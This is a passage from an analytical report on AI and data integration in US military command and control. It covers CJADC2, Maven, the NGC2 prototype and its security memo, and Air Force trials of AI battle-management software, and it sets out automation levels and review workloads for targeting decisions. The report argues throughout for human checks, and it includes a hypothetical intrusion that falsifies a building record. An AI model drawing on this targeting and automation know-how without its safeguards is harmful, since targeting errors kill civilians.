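The broadest American effort to connect data in this way is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Combined" refers to allies, "joint" to the different armed services, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The US defence department began it in 2019 as a concept, not a system, to guide many separate projects. One aim is to end what GAO's auditors call "swivel chair" analysis, in which a person reads data from one system and types it into another. Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat*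 (2025) gives the example of an Army radar crew that spots incoming missiles and loses minutes passing the details by radio to Navy ships and Air Force interceptors.

Progress has been uneven. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced that a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2, meaning a first version with just enough in it to be useful, was ready (Demarest, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, 2024). Fourteen months later, GAO found that the department still had no framework for guiding investments or measuring progress, and that the services were working largely in isolation. GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open.

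By 2026 the department was putting most of its effort into one product, Maven. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, used it. The deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, wanted to make Maven a "program of record", which brings stable funding. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026) describes a budget request to bring C2 software together on "a single pane of glass". According to FedScoop's *DOD looks to move beyond ‘fragmented’ CJADC2 deployments with $2B budget request*, about three quarters of the money, more than $1.5 billion, would widen access to Maven, and $60 million would go to a "virtual joint operations center".

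A single screen should reduce retyping and disagreements caused by working with different maps, but the shared map can still be wrong. Planners at Centcom already had Maven when they chose the first day's targets in Iran, and their list included the school with the wrong label.

### NGC2 after its largest test

NGC2, the Army's contribution to the same effort, is meant to replace separate older systems for functions such as artillery, supply and airspace with data shared across those functions. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division over 11 months, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). A team led by Lockheed Martin built a different version for the 25th Infantry Division.

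The largest test came in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers took the Anduril version to the Mojave Desert for a ten-day exercise. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that front-line troops found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful, but that they had fairly frequent connection problems and some hardware overheated. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

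Soldiers also complained that some applications did not show all the data they needed. This may be the most serious of the problems for preventing errors, because a soldier notices when an antenna stops working, but a map with half the units missing can look complete. Each application therefore needs to show which sources it has lost as well as what it has received.

Army leaders called the exercise a success and said NGC2 was ready for wider use. DVIDS's *Army leaders*, an official account, quotes the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, calling it "functional but not optimized". An earlier Army evaluation of a test in January and February found the transport layer resilient but noted that the test had not pushed it to its limits. GAO reported that later tests would examine how the data layer and the cloud work together over poor connections.

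The Army has begun with the lower layers in one corps and software in another. III Armored Corps in Texas is receiving transport and infrastructure first and handing in a network the Army began fielding in 2004 (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). The data and application layers will follow. The Pacific-focused I Corps was due to get all four layers, starting with software in October. That month the Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million for more applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

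It is not yet clear when the rest of the Army will have NGC2. The tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has said he wants the divisions equipped in two or three years. GAO found no schedule naming the units due to receive it after fiscal 2027 and no estimate of its lifetime cost. The 4th Infantry Division's equipment alone cost more than $1 billion. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the head of the formation fielding the system said in October that the timing depended on resources. The final text of the fiscal 2026 defence bill would have held back half of NGC2's money until the Army provided more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*.

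A slow rollout creates errors because, for years, divisions with NGC2 will fight beside divisions with older systems. A correction that spreads instantly within an NGC2 division may not reach one with an older system until somebody retypes it. The Army should name the people who retype corrections and check how long a correction takes to get from one division to the other.

### A common platform or common interfaces

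Programs can share data in two main ways. With a common platform, everyone uses the same core software, usually from one supplier. With common interfaces, units can use different programs, but each supplier must publish an application programming interface (API) that lets other programs exchange data with its own.

American officials cite Ukraine more often than any other example. Its military required every supplier to open its API, which let it quickly combine drones, sensors and weapons in a single C2 system, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and defense sector announce, 'Right to Integrate' hackathon sprint*. Defense One (2026) describes the requirement differently, as a common operating system for drones, sensors and weapons. The accounts are compatible if Ukraine has a shared core that suppliers must connect to through open interfaces. Both reached American readers as part of an Army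 campaign to make its own suppliers open their systems, so they probably emphasise the successes. Driscoll told reporters that seeing the Ukrainian system in Germany was his "a-ha moment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Army’s effort to ‘jailbreak’ systems already reaching troops overseas*.

The best argument for a common platform is that it quickly gets people working together. Before Maven spread, no two US combatant commands shared a capable software platform for working together across their networks. One platform also means one training course, one set of access rules and one place to repair a fault. But a fault in the core can affect every user, and a force that has trained all its staff on one product will find it hard to switch, even if the price rises or a better product appears.

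Common interfaces let a unit replace a poor program without rebuilding everything around it, but they are hard to achieve. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said in a press release quoted by Defense One that the department had seen standards "come and go" for decades and still suffered from poor implementation and closed interfaces. Even when two programs can exchange data, they may interpret it differently. If one rates confidence from 0 to 1 and another uses "low", "medium" and "high", someone has to decide which label 0.6 gets. If the receiving program has no field for the time of observation, users may mistake a three-year-old entry for a new one.

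The Army is combining a single data layer for all of NGC2 with applications suited to each division's missions. In June 2026 it picked Anduril to lead the data layer, which is built on Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry software, according to U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). It replaces Lockheed Martin's rival data layer, though Lockheed still leads the work at the 25th Infantry Division. The order is part of an agreement that lets the Army buy up to $20 billion from Anduril over ten years, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026). Other suppliers must open their interfaces to take part, and Miller warned that the Army would exclude any company that kept its interfaces or documentation closed, according to Executive Gov's *Army, Defense Firms Launch ‘Right to Integrate’ Hackathon Initiative*.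 Driscoll then issued a directive on modular interfaces, according to Edwards's *Dan Driscoll Issues Army Directive on Modular System Interfaces* (2026).

This is a reasonable compromise, since having everyone use the same version of a record matters most in the data layer. The compromise also makes the data layer the hardest part to replace. The Army could test its independence by moving a year of records into another company's system and checking whether they keep their sources, times and confidence ratings. If they do not, the Army depends on one supplier for the history it would need to investigate a mistake.

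### European Command and the risk of speeding up old errors

US European Command, which directs American forces in Europe, has tried to change both the software its staff use and how they make decisions. In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, three members of that staff, Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), describe combatant commands that still relied heavily on paper reports, PowerPoint briefings, emails and phone calls. They argue that the Pentagon's best-known projects have concentrated on control, meaning the tools for directing and monitoring action, and above all on hitting targets faster. Command means making the decisions, and most of a senior commander's decisions are about where and when to send scarce forces.

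A strike depends on a handful of conditions, such as a confirmed target, legal approval and a suitable weapon, but committing a reserve force or landing troops on a coast may involve hundreds of conditions that affect one another. European Command has moved its existing procedures onto Maven and linked them to official data. It has also brought in AI to reassess options as events change, evaluate important information and speed up actions the staff have already planned.

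A commander might plan to send in a reserve brigade once the enemy has crossed a river, a certain bridge can carry tanks and enough fuel has arrived. Software can connect each condition to a record and alert the staff when all three are met, so people don't have to hunt through emails. But if the entry for the bridge rests on an old photograph, the alert will come too early and still look authoritative. In a briefing, an engineer might have mentioned that the bridge was damaged last week. A headquarters that replaces the briefing with a dashboard has to give the engineer another way to report such damage.

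Quinn and colleagues themselves warn that new software is "not a magic fix" and that the change takes a great deal of work by the staff. The work is needed because speeding up one step can overload the next. Suppose planners propose ten targets an hour and one legal adviser reviews them all, spending six minutes on each. New software raises the number to 60. If the procedure stays the same, the adviser must either spend one minute on each target or let the queue grow by 50 an hour. Commanders under pressure will be tempted to treat the review as a formality, and the process will become worse at catching wrong targets.

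Old procedures can also catch errors by accident. A clerk who retypes coordinates makes mistakes, but may notice that a "barracks" lies in the middle of a school playground. Automating the transfer removes the typing errors, but also the clerk's chance to notice a wrong target. Before a headquarters digitises a step, it should ask what the people doing it notice and assign those checks to someone. It can then drop approvals that add nothing and limit new proposals to the number that reviewers can examine properly.

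All 11 combatant commands had Maven, the software European Command uses, by March 2026, up from ten in April 2025. Wide adoption is only weak evidence that commanders make fewer mistakes. European Command could test this by having two teams run the same exercise, one with the old procedure and one with the new, and hiding the same false records in both teams' data.

### Central or distributed authority

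When all levels of command share data, armies have to reconsider who should make each decision. A general who once waited for a summary can now see what a platoon sees, and platoon leaders have access to much of the general's information. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division says that every level can reach the same data layer and that the commander gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data". Armies can use this shared access to centralise decisions or to delegate them.

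The case for central authority is strongest where forces are scarce or decisions affect one another. If four brigades each want the only spare bridging unit, someone above them has to choose. A senior headquarters can also see that two units are about to attack the same place, and can apply the same rules on civilian harm everywhere. It may know about a ceasefire negotiation that a brigade does not.

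The first reason to distribute authority is that units can lose contact with their commanders. Enemies jam radios and attack headquarters, and in Ukraine even a small radio signal can bring a drone within minutes. A unit that must ask permission for everything will stop when this happens. Raw data can also mislead a distant general who lacks the context that people on the spot may have, and a general who spends an hour directing one platoon neglects the rest of the division. For reasons like these, many Western armies teach mission command, in which a senior commander sets the aim and the limits and lets subordinates choose the method.

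When units make their own decisions, two that briefly lose their connection may act on different versions of the same record, even if both decide reasonably. Better networks only partly solve this problem. The more widely a force distributes authority, the more it depends on everyone knowing how old their information is.

Dividing authority by the kind of decision makes sense. A brigade might fire on vehicles in open ground on its own authority but need its division's consent near an occupied building. Its orders should also specify what happens if it loses contact with the division. For example, the brigade might continue to defend itself but launch no new attacks near civilians until contact returns or a named deputy takes over. Without such a rule, a tired officer will have to invent one during the outage.

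One office should own the pump house record, or several versions will circulate, but anybody who sees a problem should be able to attach a warning. Likewise, more people can have the right to stop an attack than the right to order one. A crew member on the USS Sides thought that the Vincennes was tracking a civilian flight, but had no direct way to tell the captain who was about to fire. Letting more people object can lead to false alarms that delay a ship when it really is under attack. Commanders can limit the delay by setting a deadline for confirming or dismissing each objection.

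### The "very high risk" memo

The connections that carry a correction to every user can also carry a false record or help an intruder. Army staff found serious weaknesses of this kind in the first NGC2 prototype. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo that described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Breaking Defense obtained a copy, and Pomerleau reported on it in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

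"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo*. Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, regardless of security clearance or job. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* notes that the prototype lacked role-based access control, which limits people to what their work requires. The prototype also kept no log of users' actions, so investigators could not have traced someone who misused secret information.

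The platform also hosted applications from other companies that had not gone through an Army security assessment, which added to the danger. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code. Three more each had over 200 weaknesses that the Army still needed to assess, some of which may have been harmless. Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access. According to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), the memo also described a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

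Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that Anduril had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true and still leave the memo's concerns unanswered, because the memo covered the whole prototype, including other companies' applications and the rules on who could see what.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped his staff and the supplier to sort and reduce the risks. In early October he told Stone (2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*) that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix, and that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities. The first exercise with the division went ahead on 15 September, ten days after the memo. Garciga's answer is more specific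 than the companies', but it mainly concerns flaws in applications and gives less detail on how far the Army had fixed the access rules and the missing logs.

Later accounts describe stricter controls. By August 2026, according to Axios, every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the platform, and security teams kept scanning it afterwards. The Army had turned away suppliers that could not meet the requirements. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that the Army has also been adding attribute-based access control, which checks facts such as a user's clearance and current task before allowing a request. These are the Army's own descriptions, but the measures address the failings described in the memo and suggest that an early, frank review did some good.

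Nobody has reported that an intruder used these weaknesses, but a hypothetical attack on the brigade shows why they mattered. An intruder gets in through a flaw in a weather application. Because the platform does not restrict that application to weather data, the intruder can also reach the building records and, if the application has permission to write, change the pump house from occupied to empty. The data layer then sends the false record to every program, as it should with a real correction. Without a log, the staff cannot tell which other records the intruder changed, so finding one false record gives them reason to doubt them all.

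With the older, separate systems, the intruder might have had to break into several, and a clerk might have queried the change. But separate systems also let the wrong label at Minab survive for years, and cutting the connections would bring back that kind of error. It is better to limit what each connection can do. The weather application should be able to change only weather data. A second person should check the original sighting before any change removes protection from a building. The platform should keep its logs where ordinary users cannot edit them. It should also keep earlier versions of each record there, with a list of everyone who received it, so that staff can restore the right version and warn the people who saw the wrong one.

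During recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one NGC2 application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked into the cause. Quick isolation can stop an intrusion from spreading, but it also takes a tool away from soldiers who may be using it. If the isolated application shows artillery crews where they must not fire, the crews need another way to get that information before they fire again.

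## Choosing which tasks to give to software

A headquarters with shared records and working networks can hand many of its jobs to software. Which jobs it should hand over depends on how much harm the software could do. A program that sorts drone film can do less harm than one that picks a target and fires the guns. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to break a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can do a little or nearly everything at each stage.

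| Stage | In the brigade | Software does a little | Software does nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Filming the far bank | It marks anything that moves | It steers the drone and keeps only the clips it rates as important |
| Analysing it | Working out what the six vehicles are | It shows pictures of similar vehicles | It labels them "bridging equipment" |
| Choosing an action | Shelling, sending a patrol or watching | It lists the batteries within range | It picks one course of action |
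| Carrying it out | Sending the order and firing | It fills in the coordinates | It sends the order and fires the guns |

Designers can decide separately how much of each stage to give to software. The brigade might let software sort nearly all its film but leave the choice of action to the commander. The stages still affect one another, because the commander may base that choice on a label the software got wrong.

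### From offering options to acting alone

The best-known scale for the choosing stage dates from 1978 and has ten levels. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) reworks it around who has the right to decide. When a person has that right, software may offer many options, a few or only one. When software has it, a person may need to approve the action or may be able to veto it. At higher levels, the software acts first and informs people afterwards, then informs them only if they ask or if it decides to, and at the top level does not inform them at all.

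The paper classifies human-in-the-loop systems as ones where software has the right to decide. That is debatable, since a commander who must approve a strike can also refuse it. But a commander asked to approve one finished plan has much less left to decide than one who is shown five rough plans.

Software can wait for a person's approval before it acts, or it can act unless a person vetoes it. If a brigade officer is busy or the radio fails, software that needs approval to fire will hold back, while software that the officer can only veto will go ahead with the attack. Approval is therefore the safer rule for anything that could kill people by mistake. A veto makes more sense where delay is the greater danger and people can undo the action, as when security software cuts off a suspicious application.

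*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does most of the planning and deciding and calls on the software for help. The paper covers AI agents in general, not weapons, but a headquarters could use the same approach. A post is easier to staff and train for when its description lists the officer's duties than when it gives only a label such as "level 5".

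### Where to stop automating

Pooled results from 18 experiments in fields such as aviation and process control show that people and machines together did better at routine work with more automation. But people understood the situation less well, and they did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. The harm seemed most likely when software went from analysing information to choosing an action. One plausible reason is that people have to examine the situation before choosing an action themselves, but can skip that step when software recommends one.

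An experiment with a simulated flying task supports leaving the last step to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot released the weapon. Tracking errors were highest under manual control. On a separate monitoring task, people responded faster with partial automation than with full automation. This suggests giving pilots the final step kept them more alert, though it does not show that they would have noticed a wrongly identified target.

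Limiting software to analysis has drawbacks too. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, people managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with or without recommendations from software. Recommendations made their decisions faster and more accurate. Extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. A headquarters that bans recommendations and fills its screens with data may therefore slow its decisions without improving them.

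Jamieson and Skraaning agree with critics that existing models of the stages and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should spend less time on artificial tasks. The stages are still useful for describing who does what, but they can't predict how a tired staff will behave, so a headquarters has to test each arrangement with its own people.

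### Facts, time to check and reversibility

For each task, a headquarters can ask whether the software has the relevant facts, whether somebody can check the output in time, and whether people can reverse a mistake.

To answer the question about facts, the staff can list everything a competent person would consider and mark which items the software receives. For shelling the six vehicles, the list might include the guns' range, the position of the brigade's own patrols, the weather, who is in the pump house and whether ceasefire talks are under way. The software may have the first three and nothing on the others. It should mark the missing items as unknown. A program that treats a blank as "no civilians" or "clear sky" will give confident advice based on unsupported assumptions.

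Checking software's output is easy for some tasks and nearly impossible for others. Planning a supply route around 40 damaged bridges may take an officer an hour, but comparing the finished route with the list takes a few minutes. A prediction that the enemy will withdraw if the brigade shells the crossing is as hard to check as it was to make. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the US Air Force's C2 programmes, told a conference that restricted uses of AI let operators keep a sense of what the results should look like. They can then notice when an answer looks wrong.

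When a check is quick, even unreliable software can help. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 young adults a simulated command task. Participants had 10 seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to engage it, and could click a button to see the distances behind the software's recommendation. Without the software, they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time. With advice that was right 80 per cent of the time, they reached 88 to 90 per cent. They always did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

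Mistakes often become irreversible partway through a task. The brigade can let software pick a battery and start it moving, because an officer can call the battery back, but a person should release the shell because nobody can recall it. Mistakes in gathering information can be hard to find. If software rejects a clip that shows children at the pump house, the analyst never learns that there was anything to question. The brigade should keep rejected footage and have someone watch a random sample each day.

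| Task | Does the software have the facts? | Can someone check in time? | Can people reverse a mistake? | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag old building records | Yes, if records carry the date of observation | Yes | Yes | Software works alone |
| Sort drone film | Mostly | Only a sample | Yes, if the brigade keeps the film | Software sorts and an analyst samples what it discards |
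| Rank batteries within range | Yes, if their positions are current | Yes | Until they fire | Software recommends and an officer chooses |
| Decide whether the pump house is empty | Often not | Sometimes, by sending a patrol | Not after an attack | Software collects evidence and a person decides |
| Fire on the vehicles | Only some of them | Only before firing | No | A person gives the order |

Missile defence is the hardest case, because a mistake can kill and there is little time to check. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. With so little time, people have to make most of the decision in advance, by limiting where, when and against which kinds of target the software may act, and by tightening those limits when many friendly aircraft are flying.

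US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, is now dividing work this way. In October 2026 its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said it was building a workforce of AI agents and deciding, task by task, which work a person still needed to check. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that people still oversee all the agents' work, and that the command will give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable. This order is sensible, provided that the command gives an agent more freedom only on the tasks it has done well. Sorting network alerts well, for example, is little evidence that an agent should decide whether to shut down a server that a hospital ship is using.

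### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The US Air Force has run some of the most informative public trials of software for choosing military actions, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each of the first three sprints tested software for one function. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the usual method. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, first work through a scenario with their normal tools. Software teams watch, then spend two weeks writing programs to help the managers and testing them in similar scenarios.

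In the first sprint, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With the software, they made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force said the machines made about as many errors as people did. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the improvement.

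DASH-2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target the crew had already identified. Six companies and one Air Force team wrote the software. The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the software, according to an official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force says the software took roughly eight seconds to produce 10 courses of action, while the crews took 16 minutes to produce three.

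But some of the software's options would not have worked. The general gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for cloudy weather, when cloud could block the sensor's view of the target. The commander of the squadron that runs the sprints told DefenseScoop that some answers were wrong because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data. An experienced battle manager would have considered the weather without a reminder. A faster or more capable program with the same inputs might have made the same mistakes.

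The Air Force's figures for DASH-2 are not entirely consistent. Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds, yet Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, described the machines as sixteen times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He may have been measuring a different part of the process. Ohlund also said that the software's error rates were similar to people's. By his account, about 30 per cent of the recommendations from one company's algorithm were invalid, and one correction would have reduced that share to less than 10 per cent.

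### DASH-3 and the trials of 2026

The third sprint, in September 2025, required fuller plans, including supporting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing. American, Canadian and British operators took part, again with seven software teams. DVIDS reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. Software produced them in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable.

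Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under heavy time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background. Ohlund said the computer does not forget, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of the material under stress.

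The tool that scored 97 per cent relied on preparation by its developers, who had put all the data into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the software could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the guidance changed, and the published times don't include it.

The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is typical human performance. When a tool is picked for having the highest test score, that score may overstate how good it is. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each producing viable options 90 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 options from each. By luck alone, the best of the seven would score about 97 per cent on average. With hundreds of varied options from each tool, luck would matter much less. Even 90 per cent would be far above 48, so the software's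 advantage in this setting was probably real. Still, a buyer should expect somewhat less than the winning score.

The sprint barely tested whether developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The organisers saw no hallucinations (answers made up by a model), but software can propose an unusable weapon without making anything up. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

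Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 and got each one right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no checks in between, only about two thirds of the plans would be free of mistakes. The links between tools therefore matter as much as the tools themselves.

The Air Force began testing those links in May 2026, in a larger trial called MASH. The trial combined three functions in one workflow: recommending what could be done about a target, matching weapons to it and building a full course of action. An "orchestrator", a program written by the Air Force's research laboratory, passed data between tools from different companies. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes an Air Force captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could complete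 five or six with the software. This is one team's experience after a week of practice, and in July DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that analysis was still under way, with only initial trends showing faster decisions.

In a later sprint in 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed while the scenario was running. Changing the rules mid-scenario is a good test of whether software works from current facts, because a lawful option may become forbidden within minutes. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that measured the crew's process in real time, but it gives no accuracy figures. So far, the 2026 trials have added more evidence that tools from several suppliers can work together than that their answers are right.

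### What it costs to check the options

In DASH-2, the software took eight seconds to produce 10 options, not including the time needed to check them. Crews working without it took 960 seconds to produce three. Reviewing all 10 of the software's options therefore saves time only if each check takes less than about 95 seconds. At two minutes each, the review would take 20 minutes, and the headquarters would finish about four minutes later than the unaided crews did. Having more options to choose from may justify that delay when no fighting is under way.

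Even 95 seconds may be optimistic. While a crew builds its own three options, it learns where the tankers are and which radar is out of action. A reviewer who receives 10 finished options must learn some of this before judging them.

The reviewer could instead work down the list and stop at the first sound option. If 70 per cent of the options are sound and the faults occur at random, this takes about 1.4 checks on average, or just under three minutes at two minutes each. But faults often have a common cause. If the software has no data on cloud cover, it may put infrared weapons in all 10 options, and the reviewer will check all 10 and find none usable.

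Producing more options makes checking harder. Two companies' programs in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 95 seconds each, one person would need nearly eight hours to review the options for a single problem. In practice the operator sees the top of a ranked list, so the ranking largely determines which option is chosen, and a good option in fortieth place would probably be missed. Showing three different kinds of option, such as an air strike, jamming and waiting, would be more useful than showing three versions of the same air strike.

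Simple rules can remove some bad options before a person sees them. A program can reject any infrared weapon when cloud covers the target, or any battery that is out of range, if it has weather data and the battery's position. Each remaining option should list the few facts it depends on and when someone last confirmed them. The reviewer can then check the doubtful facts instead of rereading the whole plan.

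### How many items a headquarters can review

A headquarters also has to add up the time that checking takes over a day. Suppose it must review 1,000 items in 24 hours. One team working without a break has about 86 seconds per item. If 20 teams work in parallel, each reviews 50 items and has about 29 minutes per item. Keeping 20 teams working around the clock in eight-hour shifts requires about 60 teams.

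This example illustrates workload and does not estimate review time in any real campaign. Staff may have examined some targets for months before a war begins, and may receive others an hour before the strike.

Extra teams don't help much if one legal adviser still has to see every item. At five minutes each, 1,000 items take about 83 hours, so clearing them in a day requires at least four advisers on duty around the clock.

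Some items need more time than others. Twenty teams have 28,800 minutes between them in a day. If 800 routine items take 10 minutes each, the teams have 104 minutes for each of the other 200. But if the headquarters decides which items are routine by their label in the database, a school still recorded as a military building, as in Minab, could get only 10 minutes. The age of the record and the distance to the nearest homes would be better guides.

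If every item needs a 30-minute check, 20 teams can check 960 items in 24 hours. A commander who wants to approve more than that needs more teams or another day, even if the software can propose 6,000 items in an hour.

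## Using AI simulations to find errors before a crisis

A headquarters can calculate that 20 teams can check 960 items in a day, but the calculation doesn't account for a slower radio link, a team falling behind or the enemy doing something nobody planned for. Staff can encounter these problems in a simulation, where a mistake wastes only their time.

### Simulating with physics, people and language models

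A physics-based simulation calculates how equipment behaves, such as how far away a radar can detect targets, how long a shell flies and when a tank runs out of fuel. Analysts write rules for how each side responds, then run the same battle hundreds of times with different random events. The US military often uses the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM) for this.

Human players in a wargame give orders, and they also argue, forget things and get tired. Umpires decide what happens as a result, sometimes with help from software. In newer wargames, large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) play some or all of the leaders, staff officers and adversaries.

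These approaches are good at exposing different errors.

| Error | Physics-based simulation | Wargame with people | Wargame with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong assumption | Good for ranges, fuel and timing | Good if players from outside the planning team question the plan | Can suggest many doubtful assumptions, but may miss the same ones as the planners |
| A missing message | Good if analysts include each message and its delay | Good, because players really do forget to pass things on | Weak unless designers make some messages late or lost |
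| An overloaded team | Only as a queue, with an estimated time for each task | Good if players do their real jobs at real speed | Poor, because a model does not get tired as a person does |
| An unexpected enemy reply | Poor, because the enemy follows rules the analysts wrote | Good, but there is time for only a few games | Produces many replies, which people must check for realism |

Nobody can check a simulated general's decisions the way engineers check a simulation's physics against test firings. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have adequately validated few combat models that go beyond physics. It compares this with weather forecasting, which is reliable only about a week ahead despite plentiful data and well-understood laws. People's decisions are harder to observe and follow no such laws.

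A headquarters can combine these approaches in one simulation, using a physics model to calculate whether a shell reaches the crossing, officers to decide whether to fire it, and a language model to propose what the enemy does next. The staff should record which of these produced each result, because an unexpected flight time and an unexpected enemy decision need different checks.

### Testing one plan

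Suppose the invented brigade wants to stop the enemy from bridging the river overnight. A drone crew will watch the far bank and report any bridging equipment to headquarters, and an operations officer will then order the battery to fire. The staff could test this plan as follows.

1. Name the decision under test. Here it is whether the battery should wait for an order from headquarters each time. The staff also define success, for example that no enemy vehicle crosses before dawn.
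2. Write down the assumptions. Messages arrive within a minute, the enemy needs 40 minutes to build a bridge, the battery can fire five minutes after an order, and cloud does not blind the drone.
3. Change one assumption at a time and leave the rest alone, so that any change in the results has a known cause.
4. Run each version many times, because one run may succeed or fail by luck.
5. Have people examine the surprising runs, including successes that nobody can explain.
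6. Change the plan and run everything again.

With working communications, the plan succeeds in 180 of 200 runs (90 per cent). When the staff delay every message by 15 minutes, it succeeds in 90 of 200 (45 per cent). Chance is unlikely to explain this 45-point difference, because with 200 independent runs of each version, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The staff changed only the delay, so they have learned that the plan depends on the communications link.

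The 45 per cent success rate applies only to simulated nights on which every message is late, so it is not the brigade's chance of success in war. If *d* is the share of nights with delays, and the success rate without delays is 90 per cent, the simulation's overall success rate is 0.90 × (1 − *d*) + 0.45 × *d*. Delays on one night in five would give 81 per cent, and delays on four nights in five would give 54 per cent. The simulation provides no evidence about which is more likely, because that depends on the enemy's jammers and the brigade's radios. The 90 and 45 per cent figures also depend on the simulation's other assumptions, and both may be too high if the enemy can build a bridge in 20 minutes instead of 40.

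More runs would reduce the margin of error around the 45 per cent figure, but they would not help with this because they would all use the same 40-minute bridge.

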